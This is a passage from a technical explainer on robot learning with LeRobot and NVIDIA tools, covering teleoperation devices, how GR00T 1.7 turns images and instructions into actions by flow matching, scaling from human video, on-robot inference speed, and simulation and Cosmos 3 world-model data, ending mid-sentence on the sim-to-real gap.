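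Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, built both a leader arm and a VR system for the same wheeled humanoid robot. They chose the leader arm for fine work at a table because it gives the operator a physical sense of the robot's pose. They chose VR for tasks such as sweeping or opening doors, where the operator may need to walk alongside the robot. The operator wears the VR headset around the neck and watches the robot directly to avoid the delay of streamed video, which can make people dizzy.

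The same team also built a gripper that a person wears on the hand to record demonstrations without the robot. It has the same finger shape and camera position as the robot's own gripper, so the recordings resemble what the robot will see. It weighs 386 grams, about half as much as UMI, an earlier handheld gripper, and the whole recording kit costs less than $1,000. A person wearing it can work at a natural pace, but the robot may not be able to keep up, so Tao and colleagues slowed the recordings to half speed, which the robot followed more reliably.

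Policies trained on the wearable-gripper data got through 82.0% of each task on average, compared with 78.7% for policies trained on teleoperation data. The team tested each kind of data on a different set of three tasks, so these figures don't show which kind is better.

*Hand2Robot* (2026) more directly compares demonstrations recorded with a SpaceMouse, a Meta Quest 3 and bare hands. Three adults aged 28 to 85 demonstrated a task with a cube using each method. Software converted the bare-hand movements to robot actions and altered the images to match. The researchers trained policies on each person's data and ran them on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, 30 times per condition. The bare-hand policies did best for all three people, and their success rates varied little from person to person, while those for both controllers varied widely.

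Three people are too few to rank the devices in general, and the study tested the conversion software along with the device. The variation between people still suggests that a beginner using a VR controller with Isaac Teleop may record much worse demonstrations than an experienced user. Practicing before recording could help more than recording extra episodes.

Comfort also matters when someone has to record hundreds of episodes. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared teleoperation with kinesthetic teaching, in which a person guides the robot through the task by hand. Most participants said they would choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection.

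For a single SO-101, a leader arm seems better for precise tasks because it matches the robot exactly and rules out poses the robot can't reach. A VR controller makes more sense for someone who already owns a headset or plans to move on to a robot without a matching leader arm.

### What LeRobot users got

By late August, LeRobot users had not received everything NVIDIA promised in July. Isaac Teleop was still a separate, Linux-only example for the SO-101 that took input from either a VR controller or a leader arm. NVIDIA's *System Requirements* also lists an NVIDIA graphics processor as a minimum requirement for using input devices with real robots.

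NVIDIA's plans matched the announcement more closely. *LeTeleop*, jiwenc-nv's plan for the integration on GitHub, proposed making Isaac Teleop a built-in part of LeRobot, so that users could select it in the normal recording command. The first phase included hand tracking as well as VR controllers. Later phases would add two-handed control, full-body tracking, vibration feedback and the robot's camera view in the headset.

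Only one of the first phase's two input methods, the VR controller, had reached LeRobot by August, and only as an example. The example handles one controller at a time and allows one Isaac Teleop device per running program, so it doesn't offer the planned two-handed control. The leader arm wasn't among the plan's new input types. Hugging Face calls gloves, hand tracking and full-body tracking the "natural next devices".

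Because the tool is kept outside the package, the example uses its own scripts for live control and recording. The guide doesn't describe a script for taking over from a policy that is about to fail, so a person who records with a VR controller would need a leader arm, or some programming, to correct the policy with `lerobot-rollout`.

Much of what the example does comes from LeRobot, including the limits and inverse kinematics that LeRobot uses when a person steers the arm with a phone. For an SO-101 owner, the main additions are the headset connection, a controller with a proportional trigger, and a clutch designed for that controller.

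The integration had changed little by August 25. Hugging Face's *Teleoperators* listed version 0.6.1 as the latest stable release and still referred users to a separate guide for Isaac Teleop. NVIDIA's own software was changing faster. By September, its Isaac Sim tutorial used version 1.4.145 of the Isaac Teleop package, while LeRobot's August instructions limited users to the 1.3 series.

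## How does GR00T turn images and instructions into movement?

When GR00T 1.7 runs on a robot, it takes in camera images, a written instruction, and the robot's state, such as its joint positions. It outputs a sequence of actions, called a chunk. For an SO-101, each action is six numbers, so a chunk of 16 actions is 96 numbers.

The model has about 3 billion parameters and two main parts, as NVIDIA (2026) explained when it released an early version in April. Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a vision-language model, processes the images and the instruction. A diffusion transformer then uses the result to produce the actions. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and "diffusion" means this one starts with random numbers and refines them in steps.

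### Two networks in sequence

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the shelf", and the camera shows a cup, a bottle and a shelf. GR00T 1.7 then works roughly like this:

1. The vision layers of Cosmos-Reason2-2B convert patches of the image into lists of numbers called tokens. The words of the instruction become tokens too.
2. The language layers combine the tokens, which links the word "cup" to the part of the image that contains the cup.
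3. Small encoders convert the robot's state and the 16 actions into tokens for the diffusion transformer. At this point the actions are only noise.
4. The diffusion transformer processes these tokens in 32 layers. Some layers relate the actions to each other and to the robot's state. Others bring in the tokens from the vision-language model, which steer the movement towards the cup.
5. A decoder converts the result into a correction to the 96 numbers. The model applies the correction and runs the diffusion transformer again, four times in all.

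NVIDIA calls the vision-language model "System 2" and the diffusion transformer "System 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. The robot doesn't write out a plan before it moves, although NVIDIA calls GR00T 1.7 a "reasoning" model and says that the vision-language model breaks a task into smaller steps. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's on-robot computer, GR00T keeps only the first 16 of the 28 language layers in Cosmos-Reason2-2B and drops the last 12, which the original model needs to produce text. The diffusion transformer receives the numbers that layer 16 produces, so the user has no written reasoning to check if the robot reaches for the bottle.

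The shortcut goes back to the first model in the series. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on that model, reports that taking the numbers from a middle layer instead of the last one made the robot faster and more successful. GR00T N1 already had the same two-part design, with 2.2 billion parameters and a different vision-language model, Eagle-2. It shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a distant cup might cover only a few pixels. GR00T 1.7 accepts images of any resolution and keeps their original shape.

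### From noise to an action

GR00T uses flow matching, a method that trains the network to turn random numbers into actions like the demonstrated ones. If some demonstrations go left around a bottle and others go right, this lets GR00T learn both paths instead of an average that hits the bottle.

In training, the program takes a demonstrated action a and some random noise ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

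x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0, x is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. As τ increases, x moves along a straight line from the noise to the action at a constant rate of a − ε. The network, v_θ, has to predict this rate. It receives x, τ, the robot's state q and the tokens φ from the vision-language model, but not a or ε. Training adjusts its parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(x, τ, q, φ) − (a − ε)‖²

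where E stands for the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. In practice a is a whole action chunk, so on an SO-101 a, ε and x each contain 96 numbers.

When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated action to mix in. The program draws fresh noise, sets τ to 0 and takes K equal steps in the direction that the network predicts:

x_new = x + (1/K) · v_θ(x, τ, q, φ)

After each step, τ goes up by 1/K. GR00T 1.7 uses four steps by default.

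In the simplest case, every demonstration has the same action for one joint, a = 0.8 on the scale used in training. If the noise is ε = −0.4, the ideal network predicts 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. A quarter of that is 0.3, so four steps of 0.3 take x from −0.4 to 0.8. (*GR00T N1* prints the training target with the opposite sign, ε − a, but its run-time formula adds the network's output as above. With that sign every step would take x further away from 0.8, so the target should be a − ε.)

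Now suppose half the demonstrations go right around the bottle, with a = 0.8, and half go left, with a = −0.8. The same x could come from either action with different noise, so the network's best prediction is the average of a − ε, weighted by how likely each action is given x. The table gives x after each step for an ideal network, again starting from −0.4.

| τ | All demonstrations at 0.8 | Half at 0.8, half at −0.8 |
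|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.1 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.79 |

At first x contains no information about which way to go, so the network moves it toward the average, 0. But −0.4 is a little closer to the left route, and this difference matters more as the noise fades. The probability of going left is 55% after the first step, about two-thirds after the second and 99% after the third. The last step moves x almost to −0.8. If the noise had been 0.4, the gripper would have gone right.

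Using four steps is a compromise between speed and accuracy. In this example, noise of −0.1 would end at −0.44, which is between the two routes and might still hit the bottle. More steps would bring it closer to −0.8, but each one requires running all 32 layers again. *GR00T N1* reports that four steps worked well on every robot NVIDIA tried.

### Learning from people's hands

The biggest change in GR00T 1.7's training is the amount of video of people at work. Such video is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations, but it contains no robot commands, so there is no action a to put into the formula. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA trained a separate network to summarise the change between two video frames as a short code, and used this code in place of an action. For GR00T 1.7, NVIDIA drew on *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026), which estimated people's hand movements from the video.

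EgoScale, a paper by researchers mostly at NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. The recordings cover 6,015 tasks in places like homes, flower shops and electronics repair shops. For each frame, software estimated the position of the camera and of 21 points on each hand. The researchers expressed the wrist's movement relative to where it was at the start of each chunk, so turning one's head doesn't count as moving one's hand. They converted the finger movements into joint angles for the Sharpa Wave, a robot hand with 22 joints. The result has the same form as a robot action, except that a placeholder replaces the robot's state.

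To find out whether more video helps, Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They first measured how well each model predicted people's hand movements in 2,000 videos that they had left out of training. The average squared error L fell along an almost perfect line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of hours D:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

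The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours. The paper defines D in hours, but that can't be right, because the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours. With D in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 each time the amount of video doubles. The line has to flatten at some point, since it would otherwise reach zero at about 3 million hours.

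The researchers then post-trained each model on robot demonstrations and tested it on a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid with two Sharpa hands. The tasks were hard: rolling up a shirt, separating a card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except shirt rolling, which had 20. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

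These scores give credit for partial success, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot completed 71% of its attempts. A robot that grasps the bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6 even if the cap never comes off. Each of two separately trained copies of a model usually attempted each task 10 times, which is enough to make an increase this large convincing but not to measure it precisely. NVIDIA calls the result the first scaling law for robot dexterity, but the near-perfect line is for predicting human hands. The robot scores follow the same trend, but they are weaker evidence for a law because they cover only five amounts of video.

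*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate model. The robot's success rate across four tasks, with 20 attempts at each, rose with every increase in first-person video, up to 7,831 hours. The researchers kept the robot data and the number of training steps the same.

### Do the gains carry over to simpler hands?

The Sharpa hand is unusually well suited to learning from people because its fingers move much like human fingers. To test a less similar robot, Zheng and colleagues used the Unitree G1, which has shorter arms and three-fingered hands with seven joints each. Starting the training with human video raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and plates in a rack. The best results also required training on some recordings from the G1 itself, after the human video and before the task demonstrations.

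For the Sharpa hands, this middle stage used 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of a robot doing similar tasks at a table, with the cameras in matching positions. Afterwards, the robot could fold a shirt in 88% of attempts after training on one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations. The human demonstrations saved robot time, but they still had to be recorded with the same kind of cameras and with tracking gloves.

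EgoScale didn't test a two-finger gripper, which is an important gap for SO-101 owners. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as open questions both hands that differ strongly from human ones and how much of the gain depends on the 22-joint hand. Much of what people's fingers do in the videos has no equivalent on a gripper that only opens and closes. The video might still teach the model where to reach and in what order to do things. But in EgoScale's tests, models that learned only the wrist movements from the video did badly on all the tasks. Those tasks needed fingers, so the result is weak evidence about moving a cup with a gripper.

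### 20,000 hours or 40,000?

When NVIDIA described GR00T 1.7's training data in April, it emphasised the 20,854 hours of human video from EgoScale. Its developer site now lists about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours of simulated data.

The figures are compatible because the 32,000 hours combine human video with demonstrations on real robots. NVIDIA doesn't give the exact split. If those 32,000 hours include all of the EgoScale video, about 11,000 remain for robot demonstrations and any other human recordings, and human video makes up about half of the 40,000 total hours.

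NVIDIA says it trained the previous model, GR00T N1.6, on a few thousand hours of teleoperation. So the amount of robot data may also have grown considerably, and NVIDIA replaced the vision-language model too. If GR00T 1.7 does better than N1.6 on a task, the human video may be only part of the reason.

### Adapting the model to a new robot

Most of GR00T's parameters are the same for every robot. Only the small encoders and the decoder around the diffusion transformer have separate parameters for each embodiment, since an SO-101 action has six numbers and a humanoid's may have more than 30. A label called an embodiment tag selects which set to use. NVIDIA provides tags for robots such as the Unitree G1 and the WidowX arm. For an SO-101, nvkartik used the tag `new_embodiment`, so the model has to learn what the six numbers do from the demonstrations.

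nvkartik trained the model to predict the arm's joint movements relative to its current position, but the gripper's opening as an absolute value. This makes sense for moving a cup, because reaching for it involves similar movements from many starting points, while a closed gripper has the same value wherever the arm is.

Post-training can change only part of the model. NVIDIA's example uses 400 demonstrations to train a simulated G1 to move an apple to a plate. The language layers are frozen, so their parameters don't change, while training adjusts the vision layers, the diffusion transformer and the projector (layers that convert data from one format to another). Freezing the language layers saves memory. It should also help preserve the model's existing ability to interpret words, which matters if all 400 demonstrations have the same instruction.

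Users should check these settings before training. An example command in Hugging Face's guide to the older GR00T N1.5 turned off training for the diffusion transformer, the largest part of the model that produces movement. Anyone who copied that option to GR00T 1.7 would train much less of the model than NVIDIA does in its example.

### Is LeRobot's version the same model?

LeRobot has its own version of GR00T's code, so a copying mistake could make the robot behave differently even with the same downloaded parameters. Hugging Face therefore compared the outputs of the two versions. If a model starts from random noise, both versions must receive the same noise and the same other inputs for this comparison.

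The test is good evidence that LeRobot's version calculates actions correctly. However, Hugging Face doesn't say in the release post how many inputs it tried or how large a difference it allowed. Matching output from one set of parameters also doesn't guarantee the same results after post-training, because those results depend on how each program scales the data, orders the examples and updates the parameters.

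In an earlier test that also covered training, Hugging Face post-trained GR00T N1.5 in LeRobot and compared its scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with NVIDIA's. Both averaged about 87%, but LeRobot's version scored 82% to NVIDIA's 92% on one group of tasks and 99% to 92% on another. Differences of this size could come from chance in training and testing. They could also hide small differences in the code, so the direct comparison of outputs for GR00T 1.7 is useful.

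### Running on Jetson Thor

A mobile robot can't always rely on a desktop computer to compute its next action. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor can run all of GR00T 1.7 on the robot, and Jetson AI Lab measured how long each prediction takes on Thor with one camera and four flow-matching steps.

| Software | Vision-language model | Action part | Whole prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 47.7 ms | 68.2 ms | 126 ms |
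| TensorRT, 16-bit numbers | 27.0 ms | 45.0 ms | 81 ms |
| Optimised TensorRT, 8-bit numbers | 14.1 ms | 21.1 ms | 44 ms |
| Optimised TensorRT, 4-bit and 8-bit numbers | 13.6 ms | 17.2 ms | 40 ms |

Part of the gain comes from storing numbers with fewer digits, which reduces how much data the computer has to move. The optimised program gains the rest by doing some of the calculations on the images and the instruction once and reusing the results, since those inputs don't change between the four flow-matching steps.

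Even the slowest version can prepare the next chunk in time, since 16 actions last more than 500 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. The faster versions mainly let the robot react sooner. If the cup slips, the robot can discard the rest of the chunk and have a new one after 40 milliseconds instead of 126. A second camera would add some time because the vision-language model would have to process another image.

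The loss of accuracy seems small. On five recorded episodes, the average difference between the model's actions and the recorded ones rose by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0158, and Jetson AI Lab reports that the robot succeeded about as often as before. But the speed-up requires a patch to NVIDIA's own GR00T code, and NVIDIA's standard program for serving the model to a robot can't load the optimised version. Anyone who trains GR00T in LeRobot and wants 40-millisecond predictions will therefore need to do some programming.

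### And on Reachy 2?

NVIDIA and Hugging Face present the humanoid Reachy 2 as a partner for Jetson Thor. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches physical AI models for next-generation robots* described Reachy 2 and Jetson Thor as "fully interoperable" in its coverage of NVIDIA's January announcements. In July, NVIDIA said the connection supports running VLAs on the robot.

This means the computer and the robot can work together, but it doesn't show how well GR00T 1.7 controls a Reachy 2. NVIDIA says it validated the model on the Unitree G1, the two-armed YAM and the AGIBot Genie 1. A Reachy 2 owner will probably need to record demonstrations and post-train the model, much as an SO-101 owner would.

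### GR00T 2 predicts what happens next

NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. It is a world-action model, so it learns to predict future images as well as actions. A single diffusion transformer predicts both, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. For a robot pushing a part into a slot, the model predicts how the arm should move and what will happen when the part touches the slot.

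This makes human video more useful. GR00T 1.7 can learn to act from a video only if software has first estimated the person's hand movements, and the estimates are often wrong when an object hides the fingers. A world-action model can also learn from the images themselves, because the recording always includes the next frame. For example, it can learn that pushing a cup near the top can tip it over, even if the hand tracking fails.

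NVIDIA reports using about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, more than 19 times as much as it used for EgoScale, along with 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. In a test on 72 real-robot tasks, increasing the amount of human video raised average progress through a task from 50% to 70%.

NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. With no demonstrations of a task, it succeeded in 40% of attempts on average and completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. According to Docca, average success rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and to 95% with five. Recording five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total.

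If this held for an SO-101, a person could teach it to put a cup on a shelf in a few minutes. But the result comes from NVIDIA's own tests, and as 易 notes, the model needs some general data on how a robot moves before that robot can learn new tasks this quickly. GR00T 2's ability to learn from other bodies also depends on such data. One robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper from human demonstrations alone and succeeded in 65% of attempts, but the model had other data on how that robot moves. An arm that NVIDIA left out of the training data would probably need more than five demonstrations.

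LeRobot users couldn't try GR00T 2 when NVIDIA presented it, because NVIDIA planned to release the model's parameters and code only in December. It had published 100,000 hours of the human video. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, wrote on November 18 that the licence was still unknown. LeRobot 0.6.0 supports GR00T 1.7, and moving to GR00T 2 will take more than loading a new file because its design is different.

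In the meantime, LeRobot users can try the three policies in version 0.6.0 that learn to predict the future. LingBot-VA is the closest to GR00T 2 because it predicts video while the robot runs. It needs a graphics processor with 24 to 32 GB of memory, and users can save the predicted video and compare it with what the robot did. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA predict the future only in training. FastWAM learns to generate video with a network of about 5 billion parameters, while VLA-JEPA predicts a compressed description of the coming frames.

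## What can simulation and generated data do in place of real robots?

Recording demonstrations takes a robot, a person and a lot of time. LeRobot users can replace part of that work in three ways. They can use a physics simulator, which uses equations of motion to calculate what happens when a virtual gripper closes on a virtual cup. They can use a world model, which generates video of the same event from patterns it learned in other videos, without calculating forces. They can also train on data that other people have recorded, often with a different robot.

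Each substitute has its own typical errors. A simulator may have the wrong friction for the cup. A world model may show the cup passing through the gripper. Somebody else's demonstrations may come from a seven-joint arm when the user's arm has five joints.

### How NVIDIA's simulation tools fit together

NVIDIA's simulation software comes in layers, and LeRobot sits on top. The guide by Palma and Choghari installs them in this order:

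| Layer | What it does | In their microwave example |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | Calculates the physics and draws the camera images | Moves the bottle when the robot pushes it |
| Isaac Lab | Adds tools for training robots, including many simulated copies at once | Runs the simulated robot |
| Isaac Lab-Arena | Combines a robot, objects and a task into a test | Puts a GR1 humanoid, a mustard bottle and a microwave together |
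| LeRobot | Loads the scene from the Environment Hub and runs a policy in it | Lets SmolVLA control the humanoid |

People share such scenes on the Environment Hub, which is part of the Hub. To test a policy, the user runs `lerobot-eval` with the names of the policy, the shared scene, the robot and the object. The user can replace the mustard bottle by changing one option. The user also has to allow the command to run code from the Hub, because a shared scene is a program.

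Installation is awkward. According to the guide, users need Linux and specific versions of Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab and Arena. They must also reinstall an older version of NumPy, a common mathematics package, after installing LeRobot.

SO-101 owners can use a separate package, LeIsaac. In an example from Hugging Face, a person moves a physical leader arm, and a simulated SO-101 copies it to pick up an orange. The user needs only one physical arm instead of the usual two. LeIsaac also runs in a browser on NVIDIA's Brev cloud service, for people whose computers lack a suitable graphics processor.

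### Moving an apple to a plate

NVIDIA demonstrates the whole process with a simulated Unitree G1. The humanoid stands in front of a shelf and has to move an apple onto a plate on the same shelf.

1. **Scene.** The user selects a background, an apple, a plate and a robot from Arena's library and sets the task to pick-and-place.
2. **Demonstrations.** A person with a VR headset records 400 successful attempts over several sessions. NVIDIA advises smooth movements, stable grasps and approaches from different directions.
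3. **Conversion.** The simulator saves the attempts in HDF5, a general format for scientific data. A script converts them to LeRobot's format and adds the written instruction.
4. **Training.** The user post-trains GR00T 1.7 for 20,000 steps.
5. **Test.** One program runs the policy and another runs the simulator. The policy receives the current camera image and sends back actions, the simulator moves the robot, and the cycle repeats.

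This is a closed-loop test, meaning the policy's actions affect its next observations. It can therefore reveal growing errors that a comparison with recorded actions would miss.

NVIDIA gives two versions of the training setup. The command in its walkthrough uses one graphics processor and 12 examples per step. NVIDIA's documentation for the same task, *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)*, uses eight processors with at least 48 GB of memory each, and 96 examples per step. Both run for 20,000 steps, but the first processes 240,000 examples and the second 1.92 million.

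Each attempt lasts about 12 seconds at 50 frames per second, or 600 frames, so 400 attempts contain about 240,000 frames. The single-processor run goes through the data about once. The larger run goes through it about eight times and takes four to eight hours on eight L40S processors. Training with the single-processor command may therefore produce a weaker policy from the same demonstrations.

The walkthrough ends with a success rate of 100%, from a single attempt. This confirms that the software works from start to finish, but it is very little evidence of how well the policy performs. NVIDIA suggests 100 attempts for a representative figure, or 1,000 for a better one. On a physical robot, 100 attempts would take 20 minutes of movement, plus time to put the apple back between attempts. The simulator resets the scene itself and can run several copies at once.

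### Why the balance controller changes the data

A humanoid can fall over when it reaches forward, so a separate program, the whole-body controller, keeps the G1 balanced. NVIDIA's documentation discusses two such controllers. AGILE uses one policy for all leg movements, while HOMIE uses one for standing and another for walking.

The person in the headset decides only where the robot's hands should go. An inverse-kinematics program, PinkIK, sets the joint targets for the arms, and the balance controller sets those for the legs. The dataset stores the resulting targets for all 43 joints, but it doesn't give the policy the hand positions the person asked for.

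Suppose the person makes the same reach twice, once with each controller. HOMIE might hold the knees a little more bent than AGILE does. The hand follows the same path, but the two recordings differ, and GR00T learns from them. If the user tests a policy trained with HOMIE on a robot running AGILE, the robot's legs will be in positions that were not in the policy's training data, and the policy's commands will suit HOMIE instead of AGILE.

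NVIDIA therefore tells users to choose the controller before they record anything. It lists recording with the wrong robot set-up as the third most common reason for a bad policy in this example. The first is too few or poor demonstrations, and the second is using different action chunk lengths in training and testing. Here a chunk has 40 actions and lasts 0.8 seconds.

The problem also affects data from real robots. Two labs with identical humanoids can produce incompatible datasets if their control software differs, and that difference won't be visible in a dataset that records only the robot's name.

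### What Cosmos 3 generates

Cosmos 3 is a family of world models that NVIDIA introduced in June 2026. According to NVIDIA's paper, *Cosmos 3* (2026), a single network handles text, images, video, sound and actions. The paper describes three sizes: Edge with 4 billion parameters, Nano with 16 billion and Super with 64 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, Nano's parameters alone take up 32 GB of memory, more than most home computers' graphics cards have.

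One half of Cosmos 3's network interprets text and images. The other half uses flow matching, as GR00T does for actions, to turn noise into video, sound or actions. The model's task depends on which parts of the sequence start as noise. If the user supplies the robot's actions and leaves the future images as noise, the model predicts the video. It can also use a video to estimate how the robot moved if the actions start as noise.

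| Mode | Input | Output | Use with robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | An image and a series of actions | Video | Predict what a movement will do |
| Inverse dynamics | Video | Actions | Add actions to a video that has none |
| Policy | Images and an instruction | Actions and video | Control a robot |
| Video transfer | Outlines, depth or similar, with a description | Realistic video | Change how a recording looks |

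Video transfer is the most direct way to get more out of existing demonstrations. Suppose somebody has 50 recordings of an arm putting a cup on a wooden shelf. Software extracts the outlines or the distance of each pixel, and Cosmos 3 generates new video with the same shapes and movements but a white shelf and evening light. The arm follows the same path, so the original commands still apply. A policy trained on both versions should rely less on the colour of the shelf. But the generated video has to keep everything in place, because if the cup moves two centimetres, the old commands will teach the policy to miss it.

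### Attaching actions to generated video

Imitation learning needs actions as well as video, so Cosmos 3 places one action between each pair of successive video steps. If Tₜ₋₁ is the position and orientation of the end effector at one step and Tₜ is the same at the next, the action describes the change:

ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ Tₜ

This expresses the movement in the end effector's own coordinate frame. In NVIDIA's convention, the third axis runs along the gripper's fingers. If the gripper points at the cup and moves 5 cm closer, the position part of the action is (0, 0, 0.05) m, wherever the cup is in the room. Six more numbers describe the rotation. The gripper's opening is an absolute value, as in nvkartik's GR00T training run.

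With forward dynamics, the user supplies the actions and the model generates the video, so each video is already paired with its actions. Inverse dynamics estimates the actions from a video, which a user could generate from a sentence such as "the robot puts the cup in the sink." The estimates may be wrong, and the video may show something the arm cannot do.

Neither method directly produces a dataset for an SO-101, whose recordings contain joint angles. Somebody would have to convert the movements to joint angles with inverse kinematics, and an arm with five joints could not make some of them. When NVIDIA turned Cosmos 3 Nano into a policy for a Franka arm, it used joint positions and trained new action layers.

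The predictions are fairly accurate over short periods. NVIDIA tested forward dynamics on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real Franka arms. The models received one image and 16 actions and had to predict the next 16 frames. The 16 actions last about a second at the 15 commands per second that NVIDIA uses for this robot. Cosmos 3 Super scored 26.0 decibels on PSNR, a measure of how closely the pixels match the real video, against 23.0 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. A gain of three decibels means about half the average squared error.

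Longer videos are harder to generate because the model builds each new part on images it generated earlier. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how small physical errors add up until a grip turns into visual noise. On November 5, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced four more Cosmos 3 models that deal with this problem. One of them, Sim-Bimanual, predicts video from 59 joint values. NVIDIA trained it partly on video the model had generated so that it would learn to continue from imperfect images, which is much the same reason DAgger helps a robot policy.

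Another of the new models, Sim-Transfer, uses a simulator to calculate the contacts and the shape of the scene, and Cosmos 3 makes the result look like real camera footage. O'Shei considers this far more reliable for testing policies. That seems right, because the simulator keeps track of the cup even when the gripper hides it. But realistic images can't correct errors in the simulator's physics. If the simulated cup is too easy to grip, the video will show a convincing grasp that would fail in a real kitchen.

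### Does generated data help a real robot?

The most direct test of whether generated data can make up for scarce real data would be to train two policies on the same real demonstrations, add generated data for only one, and compare them on a physical robot.

*Cosmos 3* measures how synthetic data affects the quality of generated videos. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 Nano further on videos from five simulated datasets, then scored the videos that the model generated. With all five datasets, the overall score rose from 79.67 to 79.77, and the score for robot scenes rose from 87.37 to 87.68. Videos of simulated people raised the robot score by 1.23 points, while videos of simulated robots raised it by only 0.23. Differences this small may be chance, and even a large improvement in video quality wouldn't show that a robot performs tasks better.

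At the end of May, a policy based on Cosmos 3 Nano led RoboArena, a ranking of real-robot policies, but NVIDIA had post-trained it on DROID, which contains 76,000 real trajectories and 350 hours of robot time. The result suggests that a model that has learned to predict video is a good starting point for a policy, but it is not evidence that generated demonstrations can replace real ones. In November, O'Shei still described transfer to physical hardware as "the real test" for policies trained on video from the new models.

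### Cosmos 3 and LeRobot by December

NVIDIA's material from after July connects Cosmos 3 to software other than LeRobot. In August, the Hub page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos3 Edge Policy DROID*, a robot policy based on the smallest Cosmos 3 model, listed NVIDIA's own Cosmos library instead. On November 24, NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to running Cosmos 3 Nano on local computers with Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and video.

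Diffusers makes the model easier for Hugging Face users to try, but it doesn't by itself turn generated video into LeRobot episodes with matching actions. It is unclear whether a LeRobot release had added the promised integration by early December.

An NVIDIA guide to post-training the Edge model lists the SO-101 among the robots that Cosmos 3 supports. This support is of limited use to someone with a single arm, because each new robot needs its own configuration for actions and cameras, and the guide describes post-training as "not a single-GPU fine-tune". NVIDIA's validated run used 64 nodes (separate machines in a computing cluster).

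### Using robot data that others recorded

NVIDIA's physical AI dataset is the largest ready-made data source the company connects to LeRobot. It has more than 350,000 robot trajectories and 57 million grasps, and NVIDIA counted more than 15 million downloads by July.

A trajectory records a movement over time, so it can serve as a demonstration if it includes the images and commands that the policy needs. A grasp usually describes only where a gripper should hold an object, so the 57 million grasps can't be counted as demonstrations. A grasp can help a program choose between a cup's rim and its handle, but it doesn't show how to reach the cup or what to do afterwards.

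NVIDIA's announcement describes the trajectories as "real and simulated" but doesn't give the share of each or name the robots. An SO-101 owner therefore can't tell from the total how many trajectories come from a similar arm, and needs to check the robot, cameras and action format of each part before training on it.

Such collections can be uneven. The data behind Cosmos 3 includes about 5,360 hours of robot recordings from public datasets, and 4,370 of those hours come from one make of robot, AgiBot. The Franka Panda accounts for 442 hours and the smaller WidowX arm for 100. The paper's breakdown doesn't include the SO-101. NVIDIA kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, which makes sense because a world model has to predict what happens after a bad grasp. Anyone who uses such data for imitation learning should remove the failures first.

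NVIDIA has also published simulated data of events that would be hard to record safely. For one dataset, it used Isaac Sim to generate about 123,000 warehouse clips, including fires and near misses between forklifts and workers. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can label each frame automatically.

It is only partly clear how much one robot's data helps another. NVIDIA compared two versions of Cosmos 3 Nano on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks. One version had an extra training stage that included actions from robots, people, cars and moving cameras. NVIDIA then post-trained both on the new tasks and ran each saved checkpoint 500 times.

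| Post-training steps | With the extra stage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| 1,500 | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| 2,000 | 97.4% | 95.2% |

The extra stage saved training time, but after 2,000 steps it made a difference of only about two percentage points. It also included selected videos and other new material, so the action data may not account for all of the improvement. The test measures adaptation to a new setting more than to a new robot body, because LIBERO's arm is a simulated Franka Panda and the extra stage included recordings from real ones. NVIDIA nevertheless presents it as adaptation to an unseen embodiment.

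In a separate experiment, NVIDIA trained on pairs of data sources and measured how well the model predicted video. Adding data from Google's robot improved predictions for the WidowX by 1.39 decibels, while adding first-person human video improved predictions for AgiBot by 0.13 decibels. Some combinations made predictions worse, so it isn't safe to add every available dataset by default.

### Where simulation differs from reality

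Policies trained in simulation often do worse on a physical robot, a problem that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Friction is a simple example. Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram cup between two fingers. Gravity pulls the cup down with about 2.9 newtons. If each finger presses with a force N and the friction coefficient is μ, the fingers can hold the cup when

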